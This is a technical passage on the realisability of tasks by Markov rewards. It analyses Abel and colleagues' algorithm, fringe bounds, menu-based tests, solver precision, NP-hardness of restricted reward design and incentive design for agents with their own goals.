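Abel and colleagues' proof also uses the fact that a realisable acceptable set must be connected, meaning that one can get from any acceptable policy to any other by changing the action in one state at a time, without leaving the set. Any policy at least as good as an acceptable one must also be acceptable, so an improving path from an acceptable policy stays in the set. Two such paths may end at different optimal policies, but single-state changes between those policies pass only through other optimal policies. The fringe argument above doesn't need connectedness, but checking for connectedness is a useful test in its own right.

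The exclusive-or task fails this test because its two acceptable policies, SM and MS, differ in both rooms and the policies between them are unacceptable. The test doesn't use the transition probabilities or the discount factor, so it also shows that changing them can't make the task realisable, with a shorter proof than the geometric one. "Always move in the same direction" also fails, because its four acceptable policies differ from one another in every cell of the grid and the policies between them are unacceptable.

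Connectedness doesn't guarantee that a reward exists. Suppose the flat also has a bathroom, and the robot goes from the kitchen to the hall to the bathroom and back to the kitchen, whichever job it does. The task is to avoid doing the same job in all three rooms, so six of the eight policies are acceptable. They form a loop of single-room changes: SSM, SMM, SMS, MMS, MSS, MSM and back to SSM. However, SMM and MSS together contain the same jobs in the same rooms as SSS and MMM. The two pairs therefore have the same total value under every reward, so the task is unrealisable.

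### How large is the fringe?

Abel and colleagues state that the fringe has at most |A||Π_G| members, where Π_G is the acceptable set. This bound is too small, because a policy can be changed in any one of |S| states to any of |A| − 1 other actions, which gives it |S|(|A| − 1) neighbours. With four states, three actions and only one acceptable policy, that policy has eight neighbours, all unacceptable, but the stated bound is three.

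The correct bound on the size of the fringe is |S|(|A| − 1)|Π_G|. This is still polynomial in the length of the input, which includes the environment's transition table and the list of acceptable policies, so the theorem still holds. The fringe is often smaller because some neighbours are acceptable and some acceptable policies share neighbours.

### Algorithm 1, step by step

Algorithm 1 turns this argument into a procedure for equal realisation, in which all acceptable policies must tie for best:

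1. Change each acceptable policy in one state at a time, and collect the results that are not acceptable. This is the fringe.
2. Calculate the occupancy vector of every acceptable policy and every fringe policy.
3. For each acceptable policy after the first, add an equation that gives it the same value as the first.
4. For each fringe policy, add an inequality that makes the first acceptable policy beat it by at least ε.
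5. Maximise ε. If the result is positive, return the reward, and otherwise report that none exists.

As with policy orderings, the program also needs a bound on the rewards. Here, there are no strict comparisons only when every policy is acceptable, and a reward of 0 everywhere then realises the task.

Suppose the three-room robot must sweep the kitchen and the hall but may use either method in the bathroom. The acceptable policies are SSS and SSM. Their fringe is MSS, SMS, MSM and SMM. The other two unacceptable policies, MMS and MMM, do not appear in the program.

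With γ = 1/2, the robot makes 8/7 discounted visits to the kitchen, 4/7 to the hall and 2/7 to the bathroom. The single equation means that sweeping and mopping must earn the same reward in the bathroom. As before, let x and y be the extra reward for sweeping instead of mopping in the kitchen and the hall, each at most 2. The four inequalities then reduce to (8/7)x ≥ ε and (4/7)y ≥ ε, so the largest ε is 8/7. SSS and SSM beat MMS and MMM by (8/7)x + (4/7)y, which is at least 2ε.

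The test for range realisation drops the equations and requires every acceptable policy to beat every fringe policy. This takes at most |S|(|A| − 1)|Π_G|² inequalities, although the paper prints |A||Π_G|². Adding a threshold as an extra unknown, as before, reduces this to one inequality for each acceptable or fringe policy.

The proof in the paper's appendix is written for the range sense, although the pseudocode is for the equal sense. The proof covers both, since equal realisation only adds ties between policies the designer has already listed. Abel and Ho use the range sense when they explain what it means for a reward to express an acceptable set.

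### A shortcut when all acceptable policies must tie

Equal realisation has a simpler test. Skalse and Abate show that a set of policies is the complete set of optimal policies for some reward exactly when each state can be given a non-empty set of allowed actions so that the set contains all the policies that use only allowed actions, and no others.

One direction of the proof extends the reward used earlier for a single policy, giving 0 for every action on a state's menu and −1 for every other action. Policies that take only allowed actions then all have value 0, and a policy that takes a forbidden action has a negative value. The other direction starts with any reward and defines each state's menu as the actions that are best there when the agent behaves optimally afterwards. A policy is then optimal exactly when it chooses from the menu in every state.

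If γ is above 0 and every policy visits every state, the designer can test a list of distinct policies by counting. The designer counts the different actions that the listed policies take in each state, then multiplies these counts together. The product is the number of policies that the smallest possible menu allows. The list is realisable exactly when it has that many members. The test doesn't require a linear program, transition probabilities or the value of γ.

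For "do not mop both rooms", the listed policies use two actions in each of two rooms, so the product is 4, but three policies are acceptable. For "always move in the same direction" on the nine-cell grid, the product is 4⁹ = 262,144, but the list has four policies. So neither task can be realised in the equal sense.

Each state has 2^|A| − 1 non-empty menus, so exactly (2^|A| − 1)^|S| sets are realisable when every policy visits every state. This gives nine sets for the two-room robot, matching the geometric argument's count, and 27 of the 255 non-empty sets for the three-room robot. Range realisation allows 103 sets for the three-room robot, the number of ways to separate the corners of a cube with a plane, excluding the case where the acceptable side has no corners. Menus don't describe the additional sets, so testing for range realisation still requires the linear program.

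Menus also help to explain an experiment in which Abel and colleagues ran Algorithm 1 on 200 random acceptable sets at a time, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. The proportion of realisable sets fell as the sets grew or as their policies differed more from one another.

In an environment of that size where every policy visits every state, each policy has 80 possible partners but forms a menu only with its eight neighbours, so exactly one pair in ten is realisable in the equal sense. The fraction is the same in the range sense, because a pair must also be connected to be realisable in that sense. In the equal sense, only about one in 790 sets of three policies is realisable, and no set of five is, because 5 is not a product of whole numbers from 1 to 3.

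Skalse and Abate's version also covers policies that choose actions at random. If several actions are allowed in a state, every random mixture of them is optimal too. They conclude that no Markov reward can make "play rock, paper, and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy.

The 0/−1 reward may have a small margin, because choosing an action outside the menu in a state the agent seldom visits lowers a policy's value only slightly. Solving the linear program may give a reward with a wider margin.

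### What changes when some states are never visited

The menu result needs an adjustment when some policies never visit some states. A policy that departs from the menu only in states it never visits still has a start-state value of 0, so it ties with the acceptable policies. The acceptable set must therefore consist of all policies that follow the menu in the states they visit.

This adjusted version is derived from the definitions and is not a published theorem. The difference between the best start-state value and a policy's own is a sum over states, where each term is the policy's discounted visits to that state multiplied by how much worse its action is than the best action there. No term is negative, so the policy is optimal exactly when it takes a best action in every state it visits.

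The counting test can give a false "yes" or a false "no" here. In the earlier task with the locked kitchen door, the product is 1 and the list has one policy, so the test gives "yes", although no reward realises the task.

The counting test can also make the opposite error. Suppose that mopping the kitchen leaves the robot stuck there on the wet floor, while sweeping it takes the robot to the hall. The acceptable policies are SS, MS and MM, so the task excludes only SM, the one policy that actually mops the hall. The test compares a product of 4 with a list of three policies and returns "no". But a reward of −1 for mopping the hall and 0 for everything else realises the task, because MM never reaches the hall.

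Combining menus with the fringe fixes both errors. Each state's menu contains only the actions that acceptable policies take when they visit that state, or every action if none of them visits it. The test is whether any fringe policy takes only menu actions in the states it visits. If none does, the 0/−1 reward gives every acceptable policy a value of 0 and every fringe policy a negative value, so by the fringe argument the reward realises the task.

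If some fringe policy does follow the menu, no reward works. Any successful reward would make each collected action optimal in its state, so a fringe policy that used only those actions would also be optimal, which the task forbids. If the collected actions led it to a state that no listed policy visits, some optimal policy would also go there, and that policy would be missing from the list. Equal realisation can therefore always be decided without a linear program, using only which transitions are possible and not their probabilities.

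### When the list itself is too long

The fringe makes the number of comparisons manageable only when the list of acceptable policies is short. "Never take action a in state s" is a short instruction, but with 100 states and two actions it makes 2⁹⁹ policies acceptable, or about 6 × 10²⁹, which is too many to write out as input for Algorithm 1. The fringe doesn't help, because it includes all 2⁹⁹ unacceptable policies, each of which becomes acceptable if its action in s is changed.

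Yet the obvious reward is −1 for taking a in s and 0 otherwise. The difficulty comes entirely from listing the policies. A menu for the same environment needs only 200 yes-or-no entries, one for each state-action pair. If the designer supplies the menu directly, and it applies only in the states that a policy visits, the 0/−1 reward always realises the task.

Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, describe tasks in almost exactly this way, including the exception for unvisited states. They start with an existing reward and look for the smallest change that makes every nearly optimal policy follow the menu. Finding some reward that enforces a menu is easy, but finding the smallest change is NP-hard, even approximately. They attribute the difficulty to the exponential number of policies that a menu can allow. They can solve the problem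 efficiently when actions don't affect where the agent goes next, as with the three-room robot.

Some tasks can be described briefly but not with menus. Suppose a robot cleans 100 rooms in a fixed circuit, sweeping or mopping each one, and may mop at most ten. About 2 × 10¹³ policies are acceptable, and whether the robot may mop one room depends on how many others it mops. In the equal sense the task is unrealisable, because every room's menu would have to include mopping, which would allow the robot to mop all 100. In the range sense it is realisable. If sweeping a room earns 1 divided by the discounted number of visits to it, and mopping earns 0, each policy's value equals the number of rooms it sweeps, so the acceptable policies are those with a value of at least 90. A designer who starts from the rule can write this reward down directly, but Algorithm 1's range version could find such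 a reward only after reading the whole list of acceptable policies.

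## What does polynomial time mean when the procedure is run?

When the list of acceptable policies is short, a laptop can run Algorithm 1 in seconds. Suppose an environment has 100 states and four actions, and the task has 10 acceptable policies. The linear program has 400 unknown rewards, one for each state-action pair, plus the margin ε. The fringe has at most 100 × 3 × 10 = 3,000 policies, so the program has at most 3,000 inequalities. It also has nine equations, which require the ten acceptable policies to have equal value. The environment has 4¹⁰⁰ (about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰) deterministic policies, so no computer could store a program with one inequality for each unacceptable policy.

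The range version needs up to 30,000 inequalities, or 3,010 with a threshold.

### Where the time goes

The computer first calculates 3,010 occupancy vectors, each by solving a system of 100 linear equations. Gaussian elimination, the textbook method of removing one unknown at a time, takes roughly 700,000 additions and multiplications per system, or about 2 billion in total.

Most of this work is avoidable because each fringe policy differs from some acceptable policy in only one state, so their two systems differ in only one column. Once the computer has inverted the acceptable policy's matrix, it can use the Sherman–Morrison formula to update the solution for each neighbouring fringe policy in about 20,000 operations. Ten inversions and 3,000 updates take about 80 million operations in total.

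The linear program takes more computation. A common type of solver, the interior-point solver, would need about 500 million operations per step if it treated every coefficient as non-zero, and it usually takes a few dozen steps. With ten times as many states, each step would need about 1,000 times as many operations. Calculating every occupancy vector from scratch would need 10,000 times as many, because there would be ten times as many policies and solving each system would take 1,000 times as many operations. The shortcut therefore matters more in larger environments.

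Abel and colleagues give only rough bounds in Lemma B.2, their proof for policy orderings. They define N as the largest of the number of comparisons, the number of states and the number of actions. They estimate that computing the occupancy vectors takes Õ(N) time (proportional to N apart from logarithmic factors) and that solving the linear program takes O(N³) time (at most proportional to N³).

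The first bound is too low because it allows almost no work per policy, and just writing down how often a policy visits each state takes |S| numbers. Elimination gives a bound of about N|S|³. The second bound doesn't depend on how many digits the input numbers have, and in 2021 nobody knew of a general linear programming algorithm with such a guarantee. The theorem still holds after both corrections, because the actual running times are polynomial in the length of the input, counting the digits of its numbers.

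### How approximate methods give exact answers

The guarantee applies when the discount factor and the transition probabilities are fractions, which a computer can store exactly. The occupancy vectors are then fractions too. *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) shows that elimination can calculate a policy's discounted values while keeping every intermediate number to polynomially many digits. The same holds for occupancy vectors, whose equations use the transposed matrix.

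A polynomial number of digits can still be large. If the discount factor and all the probabilities have two decimal places, the denominators in a 100-state occupancy vector can have about 430 digits, while ordinary floating-point arithmetic keeps about 16.

The first two polynomial-time methods for linear programming were Khachiyan's ellipsoid method (1979) and Karmarkar's interior-point method (1984). The ellipsoid method encloses the possible solutions in an ellipsoid and repeatedly replaces it with a smaller one. Interior-point methods move through the inside of the region the constraints allow, shrinking the distance to the best objective value by a steady factor at each step. They usually need an extra rounding step to reach an exact optimum (Dadush, Koh and colleagues, 2026, *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity*).

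An approximate method can still settle a yes-or-no question because the largest margin ε, if positive, can't be arbitrarily small. It occurs at a corner of the allowed region, and a corner is the solution of a system of linear equations with rational coefficients. The largest ε is therefore a fraction whose denominator has polynomially many digits. If it is positive, it is at least 1 divided by that denominator, so a method that gets close enough to the optimum can determine whether it is positive or 0.

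In the example with 401 unknowns, this argument allows denominators of up to about 350,000 digits. A method that halves its error at each step might then need over a million steps before it could safely answer "no". Few tasks would come near that bound, but the proof of polynomial time has to account for it.

### When sixteen digits are not enough

Commercial and open-source solvers mostly use floating-point arithmetic and accept small violations of the constraints, commonly between a millionth and a billionth. Algorithm 1 ends by testing whether ε is positive, and this test can give a false positive or a false negative.

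A solver can answer "no" when the correct answer is "yes". Suppose the robot cleans 100 rooms in a fixed circuit and the only acceptable policy is to sweep them all. A reward of 1 for sweeping and −1 for mopping realises this task. With γ = 1/2, however, the last room gets only about 2⁻⁹⁹ discounted visits, so the largest possible margin is about 3 × 10⁻³⁰, which a solver can't distinguish from 0. With γ = 0.95, the largest margin is about 0.0125, which is easy to detect.

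The exclusive-or task can get a false "yes". Its true margin is 0, but a solver that lets each inequality fail by a billionth can return a margin of a billionth. A designer could require a margin of at least, say, a millionth, but that would reject more tasks like the 100-room one.

Discount factors near 1 cause another problem by making the equations more sensitive to rounding. The expected discounted visits to all states add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 when γ = 0.95 and a million when γ = 0.999999. By a standard estimate, errors in the occupancy vectors can be around 10⁻¹³ for the smaller γ and around 10⁻⁴ for the larger. If two policies differ only in a job that the robot does once, that difference may be too small to distinguish from the errors in the jobs it repeats indefinitely.

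A discount factor of 1 − 2⁻⁶⁰ takes only about 60 binary digits to write, but standard double-precision arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1, which leaves the equations for the occupancy vector without a unique solution. Lu and colleagues cite a result by Boros and others that a discount factor may have to be exponentially close to 1 before the best discounted policy also has the best long-run average reward, so such values are not purely artificial. Exact elimination still works at these values, and the number of operations doesn't depend on γ.

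Designers can check a solver's answer without trusting its arithmetic. Every floating-point number is an exact fraction, so a short program can recalculate the policies' values exactly under the returned reward and test each comparison. If the answer is "no", weights that make the comparisons cancel out certify that no Markov reward realises the task. If neither check succeeds, designers can use a slower solver that works with exact fractions.

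Ties are especially sensitive to rounding. If two policies tie only when some reward is exactly 1/3, rounding that reward breaks the tie. For acceptable sets under equal realisation, the menu test with its 0/−1 reward avoids this problem entirely, because it depends only on which transitions are possible. In the example, it finds the states that each of the 3,000 fringe policies can reach, looking up at most 30 million table entries in total.

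### Linear programming after November 2026

The ellipsoid and interior-point guarantees are "weakly" polynomial. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that longer input numbers make each operation slower and also increase the number of operations. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the number of arithmetic operations depends only on how many numbers the input contains, and the intermediate numbers must stay reasonably short. Without the limit on length, an algorithm could square a number n times and produce a result with about 2ⁿ digits.

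Whether such an algorithm exists for linear programming was a famous open problem, which Stephen Smale included in his list of problems for the 21st century. Dadush and colleagues still described it as open on 20 October 2026. On 24 November, OpenAI released a paper that solves it, as Kalai (2026) reported four days later in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, the 58-page paper gives a deterministic algorithm, with key claims formalised in Lean, a system for computer-checked proofs. Lu and colleagues have already adapted one of its constructions to solve a class of games.

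The new result supplies the strongly polynomial algorithm for the linear program that Lemma B.2 lacked. Elimination also calculates the occupancy vectors in strongly polynomial time, so the number of operations needed to decide whether a reward can realise a task depends only on the numbers of states, actions and listed policies or comparisons. This follows from the two results but isn't a published theorem about rewards, and it doesn't establish the exponent 3 in Abel and colleagues' bound.

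It probably changes little for someone running Algorithm 1 today. Many solvers use the simplex method, which in its traditional form moves from corner to corner of the allowed region. Another OpenAI paper released the same day disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which is that a polynomial number of such moves is always enough to get between any two corners. The traditional simplex method therefore can't run in polynomial time on every linear program. Huiberts considers the practical relevance limited, because the smallest counterexample has about 10^(10¹⁹) dimensions and real solvers don't follow the traditional method exactly. For example, they perturb the constraints slightly, and Huiberts and colleagues had already proved that a version of the simplex method with such perturbations runs in polynomial time.

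### Random tasks in small environments

In their experiment on random acceptable sets, Abel and colleagues tested 200 sets per data point for both equal and range realisation. The default environment, with four states and three actions, had γ = 0.95 and randomly generated transition probabilities. They varied six things in turn:

- the number of actions;
- the number of states;
- the discount factor;
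- the number of acceptable policies;
- the entropy of the transitions, which measures how unpredictable the next state is;
- the "spread" of the set, which measures how much its policies differ.

Abel and colleagues controlled the spread by starting from a random policy and tossing a weighted coin in each state to decide whether to replace its action with a random one. Nearly every setting produced some unrealisable sets. They also report that many sets were realisable only in the range sense.

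The default set size was two, and the two senses coincide for any pair of policies, so the gap must come from larger sets or from the way the tests were implemented. The paper's appendix also describes drawing the size at random between 1 and the total number of policies, and the two senses can differ for large sets. The default environment has 81 policies. If all of them visit every state, any set of 80 is realisable in the range sense, because a reward can make the one remaining policy the worst, but no set of 80 is realisable in the equal sense, because 80 is not a product of four whole numbers from 1 to 3.

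The calculation that gives one realisable pair in ten in the default environment also applies to other sizes. If every policy visits every state, the realisable share of random pairs is |S|(|A| − 1) divided by |A|^|S| − 1, which falls to 4% with five states and 0.03% with ten. The formula includes neither the discount factor nor the transition probabilities, so any apparent effect of either on the share of realisable pairs would come from sampling or numerical error. With 200 samples, the 95% confidence interval around a share of 10% extends about four percentage points either way.

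By the same counting, the share of realisable sets falls as the spread increases because the two policies become less likely to differ in at most one state. When the coin never changes an action, the two policies are the same, and a single policy is always realisable. When the coin comes up heads half the time, about 59% of the sets are realisable, and when it always comes up heads, 11% are.

The experiment supports Abel and colleagues' conclusion that unrealisable tasks also arise outside specially constructed cases, but it gives little idea of how often people would want such tasks. Random sampling treats every set of a given size as equally likely, whereas people tend to want tasks with some structure, such as "never mop the hall", which a reward can easily express. The share of random pairs that are realisable also shrinks towards zero in larger environments simply because there are many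 more policies. Abel and colleagues caution that their trends may depend on the environments they chose.

### Learning from a designed reward

The second experiment tested whether an agent could learn from a reward that the algorithm had produced. It used the grid with the flag and the fire, which has four columns, three rows and one blocked cell. Each move had a 35% chance of slipping to either side. The task had two acceptable policies, both extremely cautious. In cells next to the fire, an agent following either policy chose a direction from which no slip could lead into the fire, and relied on slipping sideways to make progress.

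The agent used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each state from experience. Abel and colleagues ran it 50 times with the designed reward and 50 times with the usual one, which gives +1 for reaching the flag and −1 for entering the fire. Each run had 250 episodes of ten steps, and the agent took a random action 20% of the time to explore. After each episode, they measured how closely the agent's current best policy matched whichever of the two acceptable policies was nearer, counting only the states the agent's policy would reach.

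The agent quickly learned an acceptable policy with the designed reward, while its score levelled off slightly lower with the usual reward. This comparison favours the designed reward because the score measures agreement with the policies the algorithm used to build that reward. Abel and colleagues say that neither reward is necessarily better, since the two convey different objectives. Comparing the designed reward with another reward for the same two policies, such as the 0/−1 reward, would better test whether maximising the margin makes learning easier.

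## Which limits on the reward make the search NP-hard?

The linear program can set each reward to any number between −1 and 1, as long as the rewards satisfy the comparisons. Designers often have less freedom. Their system may accept only a few reward values, or they may have to stay close to an existing reward or keep the rewards within a budget. Each of these limits can make the problem NP-hard, although some versions stay easy.

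### Rewards that must be 0 or 1

Abel and colleagues prove in Theorem 4.5 that reward design is NP-hard when rewards can take only finitely many values. Their proof covers rewards that are either 0 or 1 and depend only on the next state. Given an environment and a list of comparisons between policies, the problem is to decide whether any such reward satisfies the whole list. This problem is in NP, because a computer can check a proposed reward by calculating the values of the listed policies.

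The proof that the restricted search is NP-hard is a translation from monotone 3-SAT, a version of satisfiability. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each joining three literals (variables or their negations) with "or". In the monotone version, no clause mixes negated and plain variables.

In the translated problem, the agent makes only one choice that matters. Each action in the start state leads to a terminal state, sometimes chosen at random, and the agent gets that state's reward. A policy therefore amounts to an action, and its value is proportional to the average reward of the terminal states it can lead to. With one correction, explained below, the translation has three steps:

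1. Create terminal states "false" and "true", with an action leading to each. Require the second action to beat the first, which forces the rewards to be 0 and 1.
2. For each variable x, create terminal states "x" and "not x", and an action that leads to each with probability 1/2. Require this action to beat "false" and lose to "true". The average of the two rewards must then lie strictly between 0 and 1, so one of them is 1 and the other is 0.
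3. For each clause, create an action that leads to the clause's three literals with probability 1/3 each. Require it to beat "false", so that at least one of the three literals has a reward of 1.

A reward that satisfies every comparison therefore gives a setting of the variables that makes the formula true, and vice versa. For example, the formula "(w or x or y) and (not x or not y or not z)" has four variables and two clauses, so the environment has 10 terminal states and eight actions, and the task has 11 comparisons.

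| Actions | Where each leads | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| false, true | its own terminal state | true beats false |
| one each for w, x, y and z | the variable or its negation, 1/2 each | each beats false and loses to true |
| first clause | w, x or y, 1/3 each | beats false |
| second clause | not x, not y or not z, 1/3 each | beats false |

Setting w and x to true and y and z to false makes both clauses true. The matching reward is 1 in the terminal states "w", "x", "not y", "not z" and "true", and 0 in the others. Each of the four variable actions then has an average reward of 1/2, and each of the two clause actions has 2/3. Of the 1,024 ways to assign 0 or 1 to the ten terminal states, 12 satisfy all 11 comparisons, one for each setting that makes the formula true.

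The correction concerns clauses with negated variables. The printed proof sends their actions to the same three states but requires them to lose to "true" instead of beating "false". This ensures only that at least one negated literal is false, but the clause needs at least one to be true. Setting every variable to true would then satisfy every comparison, so the answer would be "yes" even for formulas that no setting can satisfy. One such formula has five variables and, for every three of them, one clause with the plain variables and one with their negations. Any setting gives at least three variables the same value, so some clause fails. Requiring every clause action to beat "false" repairs the proof, which then also works for formulas whose clauses mix plain and negated variables.

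### Why two values are harder than a continuous range

If the designer may also use a reward of 1/2, all of these instances become trivial. Assigning 0 to "false", 1 to "true" and 1/2 to every literal gives each variable action and each clause action an average of 1/2, which satisfies every comparison even when the formula is unsatisfiable. The difficulty therefore comes from allowing only two values.

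Allowing a third value doesn't make the problem easy in general, because one can adapt the translation. If the allowed values are 0, 1/2 and 1, the adapted version adds a terminal state "half" that must beat "false" and lose to "true", which fixes the rewards of all three states. Every literal must also lose to "true", which limits its reward to 0 or 1/2, and the average reward of each variable and its negation must lie strictly between those of "false" and "half". Exactly one of the two then has a reward of 1/2, and the clause actions work as before. The same method works for any fixed number of values from two up. This extension is a short derivation that isn't in the published proof.

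Closely spaced values cause less trouble, because the designer can solve the linear program and round the result. If the allowed values are δ apart, rounding changes each reward by at most δ/2 and the gap between two policies by at most δ/(1 − γ). Every strict comparison therefore survives if its margin exceeds δ/(1 − γ), but rounding can break ties. With γ = 0.95 and 256 evenly spaced values from −1 to 1, a margin above about 0.16 is enough.

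### How far the result reaches

The formal definition of the problem in the paper's appendix omits the condition that rewards take finitely many values; this condition appears only in the proof. Read literally, the definition describes a problem that the linear program solves in polynomial time.

The proof also depends on rewards being attached to the next state. If they could depend on the state and action, the designer could give a reward of 1 for choosing the "true" action in the start state and 0 for the other choices there. With a reward of 1 for every literal and for "true", and 0 for "false", every comparison would then hold for any formula.

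A different translation shows that policy orderings are hard for 0/1 state-action rewards too. It is also a derivation from the definitions, not a published theorem. Suppose a robot goes from an entrance to a randomly chosen room, and from there to another random room, and so on. It can sweep or mop each room, and neither job affects where it goes next. There is one room for each literal and one reference room. Because rewards are 0 or 1, the advantage of sweeping over mopping in any room is −1, 0 or 1. Three kinds of comparison encode the formula, and in each one the two policies do the same job in all the rooms not mentioned:

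- Sweeping the reference room beats mopping it, so its advantage is 1.
- Sweeping the rooms for x and "not x" while mopping the reference room ties with doing the reverse in all three. The advantages for x and "not x" therefore sum to 1, so one is 1 and the other is 0.
- Sweeping the three rooms of a clause beats mopping them, so at least one of its literals has an advantage of 1.

For acceptable sets under equal realisation with state-action rewards, the 0/−1 reward works whenever any reward does, so two values always suffice and the problem stays in P. Any other two distinct values work too, since multiplying all rewards by a positive factor and adding a constant to them doesn't change how policies rank.

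Under range realisation, two reward values may not be enough. Suppose the three-room robot, with γ = 1/2, is allowed to mop at most one room. The kitchen, hall and bathroom get 8/7, 4/7 and 2/7 discounted visits. Rewards of 1/4, 1/2 and 1 for sweeping them, and 0 for mopping, make each swept room worth 2/7 and realise the task.

No reward with only two values can realise this task. The task requires mopping only the hall to beat sweeping only the hall, and mopping only the bathroom to beat sweeping only the bathroom. Adding these two requirements shows that sweeping the kitchen must earn more than mopping it. With only two values, sweeping the kitchen must then earn the higher one and mopping it the lower, which is the largest possible difference. Because the kitchen gets more visits than the other two rooms together, sweeping only the kitchen would beat mopping only the kitchen, which the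 task forbids. Theorem 4.5 doesn't settle whether it is NP-hard in general to decide if a two-valued reward can realise a task.

### The cheapest change to an existing reward

Designers often start from a reward that mostly works and want to change it as little as possible. In the menu problem that Banihashem and colleagues study, the designer looks for the smallest change that makes every nearly optimal policy follow a menu of allowed actions. A policy is nearly optimal if its value is within ε of the best, and the size of a change is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to individual rewards.

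Scaling up the 0/−1 reward enough always enforces the menu, but the resulting reward may be far from the existing one. Even approximating the lowest cost is NP-hard. For any fixed p between 0 and 1, Banihashem and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to distinguish cases where the lowest cost is at most ξ from cases where it is more than ξ × √((|S||A|)^(1−p)). With 10,000 state-action pairs and p = 0.1, the multiplier on ξ is about 63. The result holds for every fixed ε above 0 and every fixed discount factor strictly between 0 and 1.

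The difficulty comes from choosing which allowed policy should be optimal. Once the designer has chosen one, the suitable rewards form a convex set, so the average of any two is also suitable. Finding the nearest point in a convex set is usually tractable. But if two rewards make different allowed policies optimal, their average may make a forbidden policy optimal. A menu can allow exponentially many policies, so the designer can't try each one.

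The proof reduces a set-cover problem to reward design. Given 3k elements and a collection of three-element sets, the problem is to decide whether k of the sets cover every element. The environment has one state for each element and one for each set. The agent goes to a random element state, where it can either take a forbidden action or move to any set that contains the element. Under the existing reward, the advantage of moving to a set over taking the forbidden action is slightly too small. Raising a set state's reward by 1 makes the advantage large enough for all three of the set's elements. If k sets cover every element, it is therefore enough to raise their rewards by 1, which changes the reward by a Euclidean distance of √k.

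The environment also has to prevent easier repairs. The designer could raise the reward of every set state, so the environment includes an extra state where the forbidden action leads to a random set state. If the set rewards add up to much more than k, this action becomes too attractive. The designer could also change the rewards in the element states directly, so the environment contains many copies of the element states and of the extra state, all leading to the same set states. If no k sets cover the elements, the designer has to change something in every copy, and there are enough copies to make the total change as large as the theorem requires.

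### When the cheapest change is easy to find

If actions don't affect where the agent goes next, the designer can treat each state separately. Suppose that sweeping the kitchen is allowed and earns 3, mopping it is forbidden and earns 5, and sweeping must earn 1 more than mopping. Lowering the reward for mopping to 2 would move the rewards a Euclidean distance of 3. Lowering mopping to 3.5 and raising sweeping to 4.5 would move them only about 2.1. For states with more actions, Banihashem and colleagues give a formula that makes the allowed action with the highest existing reward the best action. It raises that action's reward and lowers the highest rewards among the other actions to a common level.

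The problem is also easy when the designer lists a few acceptable policies that must all tie for best, because there is no need to choose which of them will be optimal. One can keep the constraints of Algorithm 1, fix the margin at the required ε, and minimise the squared distance from the existing reward. This is a convex quadratic program, which known algorithms solve in polynomial time, so minimising the distance is not hard in itself.

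For general menus, Banihashem and colleagues propose a local search. It starts with the allowed policy that performs best under the original reward, forbids one of its actions, and keeps the resulting policy if it improves the objective. The objective, which should be as low as possible, is the size of the change to the reward minus the agent's performance under the original reward. In three small grid environments, the search scored 1.59, 3.82 and 7.92, while making the starting policy optimal scored 1.59, 14.96 and 9.46. The search never does worse than this baseline, but it isn't guaranteed to find the optimum.

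### Paying an agent that has its own goals

Some designers can only add incentives to the rewards an agent already has. A shop, for example, can offer discounts but can't change what its customers like. In *Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning*, Zhang, Parkes and Chen (2009) consider a designer who wants an agent to follow a particular policy and can provide only limited incentives. If the designer knows the agent's reward, they can find suitable incentives with a linear program. If not, they infer the reward by offering incentives and observing how the agent responds.

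Zhang and Parkes (2008) showed in *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation* that the problem becomes NP-hard if the party wants whichever policy brings it the most value, rather than a particular policy. This again requires choosing one of exponentially many policies.

*Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs* (Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example of why budgets make the search hard. The agent goes to one of N rooms at random. In each room it can do nothing, which is worth 0 to everyone, or do a job that takes the agent some effort and benefits the principal, who pays the agent. To get the job done in a room, the principal has to offer a bonus that covers the agent's effort there, and the bonuses together can't exceed a fixed budget.

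This is the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit. Suppose the budget is 10 and the jobs in three rooms cost 6, 5 and 5 and are worth 9, 7 and 7. The first job has the best ratio of value to cost, but paying for it leaves too little for either of the others. The principal does better to pay for the other two, which are worth 14 together. As in the easy case of the cheapest-change problem, the agent's action in one room doesn't affect what happens in the others, but here the shared budget links the rooms.

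Unlike finding the smallest change, this problem can be approximated well in some environments. Ben-Porat and colleagues give an algorithm for trees, where only one state leads to each state. It matches the best result possible within the budget by exceeding the budget by a small fraction α, and its running time grows with (|S|/α)³. They also give an approximation for environments with deterministic transitions and a fixed number of steps.

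These results assume that an indifferent agent does what the principal prefers. A bonus of 6 for a job that costs 6 leaves the agent indifferent, but realising a task requires the agent to strictly prefer it, so the principal would have to pay slightly more, which may exceed the budget. In *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024) show that when payments depend only on the state, it may be impossible to give the agent a unique best response. They also prove that if the principal can get the best possible payoff without spending the whole budget, there is a solution that is robust to how the agent breaks ties.

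### When the agent's own reward is unknown

Savas, Gupta and Topcu (2020), in *On the Complexity of Sequential Incentive Design*, study a principal that has no fixed budget but knows only that the agent's reward is one of a finite list, called its possible types. The principal wants the agent to reach a set of target states with the highest possible probability, and to minimise the expected payment to the most expensive type. The agent considers only its immediate reward and the current offer.

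This problem is PSPACE-hard. The principal learns about the agent's type from each response to an offer, so the best next offer can depend on the whole history. A plan that covers every possible history can be exponentially large. If the agent's reward is known, the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

Incentives that depend on history are not Markov rewards. A restricted version of the problem, in which the principal must fix one payment for each state-action pair in advance, is closer to the original question. Savas and colleagues prove that the decision version of this restricted problem is NP-complete, even when transitions are deterministic. This version is easier than the adaptive problem under the usual assumptions about complexity classes, but the payments may cost more because the principal can't use what it learns. They also identify an easy case. When one type always demands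 at least as much as any other, the principal can plan for that type alone with a linear program.

### Using more than one reward

If no single reward realises a task, the designer can use several rewards and set a minimum value for each, as in the exclusive-or task. Miura shows that when this works, the designer never needs more rewards than there are bad policies, because each reward can rule out one of them. Often far fewer are enough, since one reward may rule out many.

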